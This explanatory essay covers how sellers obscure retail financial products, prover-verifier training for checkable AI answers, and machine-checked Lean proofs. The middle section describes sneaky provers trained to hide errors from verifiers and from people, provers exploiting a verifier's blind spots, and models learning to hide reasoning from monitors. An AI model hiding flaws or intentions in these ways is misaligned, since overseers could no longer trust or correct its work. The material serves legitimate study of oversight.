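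When the moratorium began, Ali asked in *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected* whether sales would plunge. Sales have since recovered. SRP reports that 35 publicly offered products raised €2.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, compared with €2.7 billion from 112 products in early 2014. FSMA's *Introductory Brochure* credits the moratorium with substantially reducing complexity, which seems likely given how many products the regulator turned away. However, the sales figures and the list of blocked products do not establish whether savers ended up with more money.

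Norway went further and banned the sale of structured products to retail investors in 2008, the only country to do so according to Célérier and Vallée. Banks can't get around a ban by moving complexity into an index. But a ban also removes the simple guarantees that seem to have helped cautious Swedish households, so whether it helped Norwegians depends on whether they put their money into cheap index funds or left it in deposits.

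### Plain words and standard summaries

Limits on complexity put the burden on the people who design and sell a product, while disclosure rules leave part of it with the buyer, who still has to read what the seller writes and act on it.

In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to write the most prominent parts of a prospectus in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. The S&P 500 funds discussed earlier show how little this can achieve by itself. More than 20 years later, Deutsche's expensive fund still used about four times as many words as Schwab's cheap one to state the same goal. The difference might have been larger without the rule. But a company can write short sentences and still write more of them than it needs, and a reader can understand a clear description of an expensive fund without learning that a cheaper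 one exists.

The European Union instead requires a standard summary. Since 2018, anyone selling a structured product to households has had to provide a key information document of at most three pages that sets out the risks, possible returns and costs. AMF-ACPR explains that the entry cost shown for a structured product is the difference between its price and its theoretical fair value. This is essentially the markup that Célérier and Vallée had to calculate themselves. But it is still an estimate based on each issuer's own assumptions, so two banks could report different costs for the same formula.

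Sellers must also tell clients the total cost of an investment in advance, but only 2 of the 15 firms that AMF-ACPR questioned did so correctly. Some gave no figure because the client had already received the key information document. Others spread the cost over several years, although the client pays all of it at the start.

In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment with prepaid cards, totals helped people avoid a clearly worse card, which supports putting one cost figure in the summary. But the cards were much simpler than structured products, and the experiment provides less evidence about the rest of a three-page document that someone may read in a bank branch with an adviser waiting.

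The European rules are changing. AMAFI reports that the EU reached a political agreement in late 2025 on its Retail Investment Strategy, which is meant to ensure that investors get value for money. Pôle commun ACPR-AMF's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) promised further work on the strategy in 2026. The AMF has also published a working group's study on clearer information about structured products, but it hasn't changed its guidance to sellers as a result.

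### How sellers game a disclosure rule

A summary figure meant to inform buyers can also change how sellers behave. Gu and Wenzel (2020), in *Curbing Obfuscation*, describe a study by Duarte and Hastings (2012) of Mexico's private pension funds, which charged several kinds of fee. The government combined these into a single published index so that savers could compare funds. Savers trusted the index and became very sensitive to it. The funds responded by raising the fees that had less weight in the index.

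Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund charges savers on both their contributions and their existing savings, and that the two charges matter equally to a typical saver. The official index weights the first charge at 80% and the second at 20%.

| | Charge on contributions | Charge on savings | Official index | Typical saver's average charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
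| After | 5 | 25 | 9 | 15 |

The fund now looks 10% cheaper but costs the typical saver 50% more. Better weights would help, but no single set suits everyone. A young worker with little saved cares mostly about the charge on contributions, while someone close to retirement cares mostly about the charge on savings. The index made people notice fees, as intended, but the more closely they followed it, the more a fund could gain by gaming it.

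The 2007 European directive requiring distributors to disclose their fees may have had a similar effect. Célérier and Vallée suggest that it gave banks more reason to hide profit in the payoff formula. They explain that this is hard to test because the directive took effect during the financial crisis, in most countries at almost the same time, and for many kinds of investment at once, so there was no obvious unaffected group to compare with. The evidence from Mexico is stronger because Duarte and Hastings could see the funds change their fees in response to the index.

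### Requiring precise statements

Instead of hiding a number in a formula, sellers can be vague about it. A college ranked tenth, for example, may describe itself as "top ten". *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested a rule against such vagueness with 158 people in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender privately saw a number from 0 to 5, and a receiver tried to guess it. The sender earned more if the guess was high, while the receiver earned more if it was accurate. Some senders could report any range that contained the true number. Others had to report the exact number or stay silent.

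When vague reports were allowed, a sender whose number was 2 would typically report "2 to 5". A suspicious receiver guessed 2, but a naive one guessed 3.5, the middle of the range. Under the precise rule, the same sender might stay silent, and a naive receiver would then guess 2.5, the middle of all the possible numbers. The precise rule reduced the naive receiver's error from 1.5 to 0.5, but it could leave the suspicious receiver worse off, because he can infer less from silence than from "2 to 5".

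In an experiment by Deversi and colleagues, senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague, but only 51.5% of the time when they had to be exact. Even so, naive receivers made significantly smaller mistakes under the precise rule, and sophisticated receivers' mistakes didn't clearly increase. For all receivers together, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. It became significant when the researchers kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders had played as the theory predicted. They chose this restriction after the fact, although they reasonably argue that firms would make fewer mistakes than students playing a new game.

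Some senders responded to the ban on vagueness by saying nothing. The ban would have worked better if they had been required to disclose, because every receiver understood an exact number. But senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment had to disclose exact information, and many of them presented it as a sum of twenty numbers. To prevent both silence and needless complexity, a regulator has to require sellers to disclose the fact in a specified form.

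### Making the seller check

A duty to test understanding makes the seller responsible for more than handing over a document. The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products still on sale, requires financial firms to support their customers' understanding and, where appropriate, to test their communications. In principle this is harder to game than a rule about wording, because a firm that writes short sentences nobody understands would still breach it, but the firm usually designs the test.

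France has a narrower duty. Before selling a structured note to an ordinary client, a firm has to assess what the client knows about such products. AMF-ACPR reports that all 11 advisory firms the regulators questioned on this point had a questionnaire, but only three of the questionnaires were satisfactory. Of six firms that carried out orders without giving advice, only one had a satisfactory questionnaire. Many questionnaires asked clients to rate their own knowledge or answer yes or no, and some had no specific questions about structured notes.

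Asking clients to rate their own understanding is an especially poor test. Many of Jin and colleagues' players overrated their arithmetic just after doing it, and a client who has never owned a structured product has even less basis for judging. AMF-ACPR praises a stricter practice among some intermediaries, which give financial advisers a technical test and don't supply products to those who fail. A firm that sets its own clients a hard test, however, loses a sale each time one of them fails.

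Sellers can also avoid a duty when its definitions exclude their products. Célérier and Vallée point out that the 2007 European directive introduced tests of whether a complex product suited a client. But most structured products took the legal form of regulated investment funds, which the directive classed as "non-complex", so the tests didn't apply to them. The directive's replacement treats structured products as complex.

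### Capping the fee

The best evidence of a financial benefit comes from the US CARD Act of 2009, which restricted late fees and over-limit charges on consumer credit cards but didn't require anyone to understand the product. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2015) used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. They estimated that the limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for people with low credit scores, saving consumers $11.9 billion a year in total.

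Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that banks raised interest charges to make up for the lost fees, or that they lent less. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel market, by contrast, a cap on the parking charge would push up the price of a room. The banks had apparently been keeping much of the fee money as profit, as the firms do in Carlin's model.

The same law also required card statements to show how much interest customers would save by paying off their balance within three years. Slightly more people then paid the amount needed to do so, but Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of a change in overall payments. The cap and the disclosure are useful to compare because they applied to the same product under the same law, though they targeted different costs.

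A cap is harder to apply to the markup on a structured product than to a late fee, which anyone can see. The regulator would have to check each bank's estimate of fair value, and the bank could respond by choosing more favourable assumptions. France doesn't cap fees on structured products, though AMF-ACPR reports that some insurers refuse products whose total costs exceed 10%.

Belgium puts pressure on prices without setting a general limit. In 2024 its financial regulator, the FSMA, carried out 234 value-for-money reviews of insurance products, 178 of them on the class of life insurance that includes structured products. The Brussels Times' *Financial watchdog leads fight against overpriced insurance products* reports that, according to the regulator, its intervention had led to price cuts or withdrawals for hundreds of products. This is promising, but it doesn't estimate how much buyers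 saved.

### Regulate the seller or help the buyer?

Gu and Wenzel built a model to compare rules that make obfuscation costly for firms with policies that make consumers harder to confuse. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how complex to make its offer before setting a price. Unlike Carlin's buyers, these consumers never buy an offer they don't understand, so a complex offer drives customers away.

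A firm may still gain from complexity because it weakens price competition. If some people understand only the rival's offer, the rival can charge them a high price and has less reason to fight for everyone else. The complex firm can then undercut the rival and still make a profit. In the equilibrium that Gu and Wenzel consider most likely in established markets, one firm is completely transparent and the other is complex. If s is the share of consumers whom the complex offer confuses, consumers keep

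(1 − s)²

of the product's value, on average. The complex firm earns s × (1 − s) before the cost of obfuscating, so it adds complexity until confusing more people would cost more than it brings in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each 0.1 of complexity initially confuses 10% of consumers and costs the firm 2% of the product's value. One policy doubles that cost, and the other halves the number of consumers confused by the same amount of complexity.

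| | Complexity chosen | Consumers confused | Value consumers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.4 | 40% | 36% |
| Obfuscation costs firms twice as much | 0.3 | 30% | 49% |
| Complexity confuses half as many people | 0.6 | 30% | 49% |

Both policies help consumers equally here, but helping consumers directly leads the firm to make its offer 50% more complex. Direct help can also backfire if people who feel protected become less careful. Further complexity may then confuse them more easily, and the firm may add so much that more people end up confused than before. Gu and Wenzel give the Mexican fee index as a possible example, but say they know of no systematic evidence on how often this happens in retail finance.

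Gu and Wenzel conclude that rules on firms always curb obfuscation, but they acknowledge that this holds only if the rule makes obfuscation more expensive. In their model, a rule that firms can easily get around has no effect. France's limit raised the cost of adding mechanisms but not of adding scenarios, so it fits the model only in part. The model also predicts that the more transparent firm charges more on average, but they note that Célérier and Vallée found the opposite for structured products.

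### Measured and plausible benefits

Only the limit on credit card fees has a measured financial benefit, and it applied to charges that a regulator could easily identify. The French limit on mechanisms had a measured effect on the products, which became simpler in the way the AMF counted but somewhat more complicated in a way it didn't. Belgium's stricter criteria, which cover the size of the jumps in a formula as well as the number of clauses, seem harder to get around, but no one has compared what savers earned with what they would have earned without them. Precise statements have a measured benefit for naive players in a laboratory.

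The benefits of plain wording, summary documents and duties to test understanding are plausible but much less certain. Mexico's index shows that buyers will respond to a simple figure, which many disclosure rules don't get them to do. It also shows that sellers will respond to how the regulator calculates that figure. To find out whether any of these rules worked, a regulator would have to measure what buyers paid and received, because sellers can improve the wording, the count or the index without offering a better product.

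## Can AI models be trained to give answers that are easy to check?

An AI developer can look for ways around a check in advance, whereas a financial regulator publishes a rule and then waits to see how sellers get around it. The developer can train one model to check work and another to get bad work past the check, then retrain the first on whatever got through. Researchers call this a *prover-verifier game*.

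### A prover nobody trusts

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the original prover-verifier game. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, sends a message to a weaker model, the verifier, which must answer a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The prover therefore earns reward by helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and by misleading it when the correct answer is no.

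A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always get it to accept a true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can get it to accept a false one. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejects every claim is sound but useless.

In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could see only the part of the grid that the prover chose. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. When there was no plus, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, with almost no success. They also trained a verifier alongside a prover that always shared its goal. That verifier accepted every false claim once a prover tried to deceive it.

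The result depends on whether the prover or the verifier chooses its strategy first. If the prover must choose its messages first, the verifier can learn from any pattern that separates true claims from false ones, so the prover does best to send messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier must choose a rule first, before it sees the question, it does best to choose one that only true claims can satisfy. They prove that in this second version, the verifier is always complete and sound when neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

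### One round on a school problem

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. They used two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
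2. The prover trained against that verifier on a separate set of problems. An instruction told it to be either helpful, and solve the problem correctly, or sneaky, and hide a mistake in the solution.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and began again.

The prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role, including that solution. If v is above zero, the reward is v when the solution suits the prover's role (correct if helpful, wrong if sneaky) and −v when it doesn't. If v is zero or below, the reward is −1 either way.

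Suppose Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem is to find the father's age, which is 45. The two wrong solutions in the table are the sneaky prover's answers, as printed in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The scores are invented and average 1.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | v | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
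|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Muddled working, then 45 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

Training for correctness alone would give the muddled solution full marks. Here the helpful prover loses as much for it as for the blunder in the last row, so clear writing affects the score. The solution that reaches 75 is the sneaky prover's best attempt, because its arithmetic is right and its only error is using the wrong number for Shawna's age. In the next round the verifier trains on solutions like it, marked as wrong, and the trick stops working. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones contained subtler flaws.

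The flat penalty for unconvincing work mattered. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the prover's role first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit that role. The helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a tiny model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the styles also differed in early rounds, but by the last round the tiny model did little better than guessing.

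### The effect on human readers

In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as they did with less optimized solutions. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems. No human rated solutions for clarity during training, so the small verifier was a reasonable substitute for a hurried person.

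The helpful prover kept only about half of the accuracy gain that training for correctness alone produced, a loss called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness alone. Some of the gap may be avoidable, since Kirchner and colleagues made the prover use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it.

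People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the paper's other results, although the abstract reports them together. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue may explain the decline, although practice should have made them more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the finding is right, training a model this way also produces one that is good at hiding mistakes from people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that sneaky model to train other models to look for errors.

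### When the checker becomes the target

Training a model against a checker can teach it to exploit the checker's blind spots. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score, which is close to ordinary RLHF. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% because it had found wrong solutions that scored well. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the next collapse in accuracy. But people in the same small pilot found the later solutions no easier to judge, so a checker can become harder to fool without the work becoming clearer to human readers.

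The verifier's size made a large difference. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack the researchers tried, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father contained a long discussion of "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover never became more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

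Kirchner and colleagues think there are real reasons for this, though poorly chosen settings might also explain it. A verifier that is too weak can't check the work, and a prover the same size as its verifier may easily predict the verifier's mistakes. A developer would therefore have to find a suitable size by experiment, and might have to do so again for each new model. Surviving a few attacks also doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, since a different attack might work.

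Other experiments have found that penalizing a model for what a monitor can see can teach the model to hide it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly worried that pressure on a model's reasoning might limit its accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. They suggested leaving the reasoning alone and training another model to turn it into a readable argument.

### One model to solve, another to explain

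Kim and Lee built such a system. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution and earns a reward if the new version convinces the verifier and keeps the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
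| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, so on this measure the tax disappeared. But the last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary game lowered accuracy by about 35 points here, compared with about 20 in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model had to write its proof without first reasoning in private, which could account for much of the loss.

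A translation counted as faithful if its final answer matched the solver's, and 99.8% of translations passed this test. But a translator could pass while ignoring everything else the solver wrote. This may not matter in school mathematics, where an argument can be valid regardless of how the solver reached the answer. It would matter if an overseer wanted to know why a model had recommended a drug or deleted a file, because a justification written afterwards could leave out the real reason.

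Another difficulty is that the solver was wrong 43% of the time, and a faithful translator must then argue for the wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that in these cases the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to trick the verifier. Their training reward penalizes making a wrong answer convincing, but with four translations per problem this penalty can't exceed about 1.7 points, while a translation that scores below average loses 2. The translator therefore still does better by being a little more convincing than usual, and the system relies on the verifier to reject the result.

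Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people would catch more mistakes.

### Writing that another model can continue

Other researchers have dropped the sneaky prover and rewarded text that a weaker model can continue. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to school mathematics. In *tandem training*, a strong model and a weaker one write each solution together, and a coin toss decides which model writes each word. Only the strong model learns, and it earns a reward if the joint answer is correct, so it benefits from writing text that its partner can continue correctly. In one test, the strong model began with a special notation for arithmetic that its partner didn't use. Its use of the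 notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training updates, and it remained more accurate than the weaker model.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using a copy of the model from before training as the weaker partner. The tandem-trained model did about as well alone as one trained in the usual way. They then let the partner write every other step and measured how often at least one of four attempts succeeded. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the model trained in the usual way.

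These results suggest that the tax can be close to zero, at least for a model with 4 billion parameters. Jiao and colleagues also give a reason to expect it to return in stronger models. They cite analyses that attribute part of the gain from training for correctness to the places where a model's text differs most from its original writing. They also mention that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solves puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented. If such shorthand helps a model think, forbidding it could make the model perform worse.

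In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off at three points and had three other models finish it. They rewarded the first model more when the others reached its answer. This training alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, and adding a reward for correctness to the same score didn't solve the problem because the two goals interfered with each other. Separately training the model on correct final answers, but not its reasoning, worked better. Its accuracy rose to 1.5 to 1.8 points above where it had started, but was still about 1 to 1.5 points below that of a model trained only for correctness.

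Training improved legibility only slightly. A model acting as the reader gave the reasoning an average score of 94, compared with 93 before training and 91 after training for correctness alone. Usefully, the reward for clear reasoning doesn't require known answers. The other models only have to agree with the first, though they could all agree on the same mistake.

Continuing a solution is a different ability from finding errors in it. A weaker model might carry an error forward without noticing, and these methods include no opponent that tries to hide errors. Roytburg and colleagues found that the two abilities go together in mathematics, but they warn that this is a correlation, so training for one might not improve the other.

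### Beyond school mathematics

The prover-verifier game requires problems whose answers the developer already knows, but an overseer most needs legible work on problems that nobody has the answers to. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write clearly on problems with known answers will also do so on the others. They couldn't test this because they trained on a single set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. They also point out that some judgements are hard to justify in words. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could write an argument that it belongs to that friend.

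Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, worked on olympiad problems that ask for a proof and often have no final answer to check. Experts scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores, then used the verifier's scores to train a prover. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right low score but inventing the flaw, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, although the second checker gave those ratings.

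They also rewarded the prover for assessing its own proofs honestly. Without that training, it tended to declare a proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts checked these proofs, so the prover had clearly learned more than how to satisfy its verifier. But the experts judged whether the proofs were right, so their marks are only weak evidence of how easily a less expert reader could follow them.

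Code needs similar work because tests can miss faults, as they did with the tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) studies how to train models to score programs on what would happen if they ran, without running them. Such a model could serve as the verifier in a game about code, but it would have to be weak enough for clear writing to make a difference. If it could follow any program, however tangled, training would not push the prover to write clearly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the theory to games with several provers and verifiers, including contests between two provers that resemble the debates described earlier.

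Training on planted mistakes may also prepare a verifier poorly for real ones. Roytburg and colleagues had a model insert errors into correct reasoning, then compared how well weak checkers caught these errors and natural ones. On mathematical reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, the checkers' score, which is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms, fell from 0.83 with planted errors to 0.47 with natural ones. The natural errors came from harder problems, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a verifier trained mainly on a sneaky prover's work could have the same weakness.

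Text that suits a small model may not suit a person either. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover began its solution to the problem about Shawna's father by writing that it would calculate Aliya's age, then wrote that the question gave her age as 3. Reading this takes an extra second or two in a three-line sum. If the prover explained every step of a long proof this way, someone with ten minutes to check it might not reach the end.

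## Does checking by machine remove the need to understand?

A computer can check a proof that no person would finish reading. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for *formal proofs*, in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

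Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and an attempt to write it out as ordinary text had passed 250,000 pages. Yet the communities that build Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### How a program checks 17 million lines

Each step of a Lean proof names the earlier results it uses and the rule that combines them. A program called the *kernel* applies the rule and compares the outcome with what the step claims. For example, the rule gives "7 is odd" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" and "7 is a prime greater than 2". The kernel would reject a step that claimed "9 is odd" from the same two results, even though this is true.

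In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. Nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

Making a false proof longer therefore doesn't help it pass the kernel. A false proof must contain at least one invalid step, and the kernel rejects that step whether it comes in line 10 or line 10 million. The author of a Lean proof has to supply every step, so checking exposes any gap, and nobody has to search for it the way the buyer of a CDO had to search for a trap.

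A longer proof does take more computing time to check. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Few people own such a machine, so most must rely on reports from those who do. But dozens of people compiled the proof, and they all got the same file to check.

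On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it. The original had more than 200 times as many lines, so nearly all of its length was added complexity. Nobody profited from the extra length, since the kernel would have accepted either version. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version wasn't the clearest.

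### What people still have to read

Lean's kernel can check that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but a person has to decide whether it is the conclusion they wanted. For the Riemann hypothesis, this means reading two lines of Lean about the zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

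Even a two-line statement requires care. The Lean statement writes the excluded even numbers as −2(n + 1), where n is any natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the list starts at −2. Many textbooks start them at 1, and under that convention the list would start at −4, the zero at −2 would be a counterexample, and the hypothesis as written would be false.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof. Experts had vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't adjust it to fit what they had proved.

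A producer who writes both the statement and the proof has more freedom. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives a plausible Lean version that is wrong because it allows the numbers to be zero. The table adds a version with an extra condition.

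| Numbers the Lean statement covers | What the kernel would accept | What this would establish |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c are positive | A proof, which took Anthropic 13 million lines | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| a, b and c may be zero | A one-line disproof: 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | Nothing about the theorem Fermat meant |
| a, b and c are positive, and c is no larger than a | A short proof: cⁿ is at most aⁿ, so it is less than aⁿ + bⁿ | Only the easy cases |

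All three results would be formally correct. A mathematician would notice the false disproof at once, because the theorem is known to be true. The third version is easier to miss, especially if the extra condition is part of a definition in another file. For this reason, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes their proofs.

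Some statements are far longer. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. A mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem weaker, as in the last row of the table, because a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

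Reading a statement is also harder than it sounds. In Kaufman and Murali's study, programmers missed about half of the wrong assertions, even though the assertions were short.

Hidden assumptions are easier to find. Lean lets an author leave a proof blank or add an axiom, but it can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland and Rubinstein both found only Lean's three standard axioms, such as the rule that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) also assumes three results from published papers. Lean has checked only the deduction from those results, so a mistake in one of the papers could invalidate the conclusion.

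### A false proof that passed

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted the disproof. As de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), it exploited a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug, also accepted it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

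Lawrence Paulson, who develops a rival proof assistant, concluded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checkers may add little. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, concluded the opposite, because the false proof had needed two separate bugs. A second checker makes an accidental error less likely to pass, but it gives less protection against a person or training process searching for a way past both checkers.

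Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker works. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote the checker, called con-leche, and a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

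Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote one of its checkers, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks. This would be worrying if the verdict rested on Claude's opinion, but Chris Bailey's checker, nanoda, accepted the same proof, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

### Seven hundred papers, some with code

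OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error, which a reader can easily overlook but Lean's kernel would have caught. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) says the papers contain "some tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written.

Lean code didn't always mean that a computer had checked a paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper might easily have assumed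 it did.

A written proof can also differ from the formal proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds if the result compiles, even if it has changed the argument. Their examples include OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down. Such a mismatch doesn't make the formal theorem false, but people who study the written version may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

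Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the worst case, and their examples don't show how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper.

### Is a correct proof enough?

In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem reliably brought new ideas, which mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for this.

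*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) describes a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. When proofs were hard to find, the number of solved problems was a fairly accurate measure of progress. Now that AI can produce many proofs quickly, Tao thinks optimizing for that number alone does active harm. A reward model's score can fail in the same way.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far understanding can lag behind machine checking. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to explain the proof to people, with help from three companies' AI tools. Although the theorem was already certain, the guide only reduces it to thirteen simpler claims and doesn't prove any of them outright.

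Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less troubled by this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people wrote over decades, is already too much for any one mathematician to absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may also take many people.

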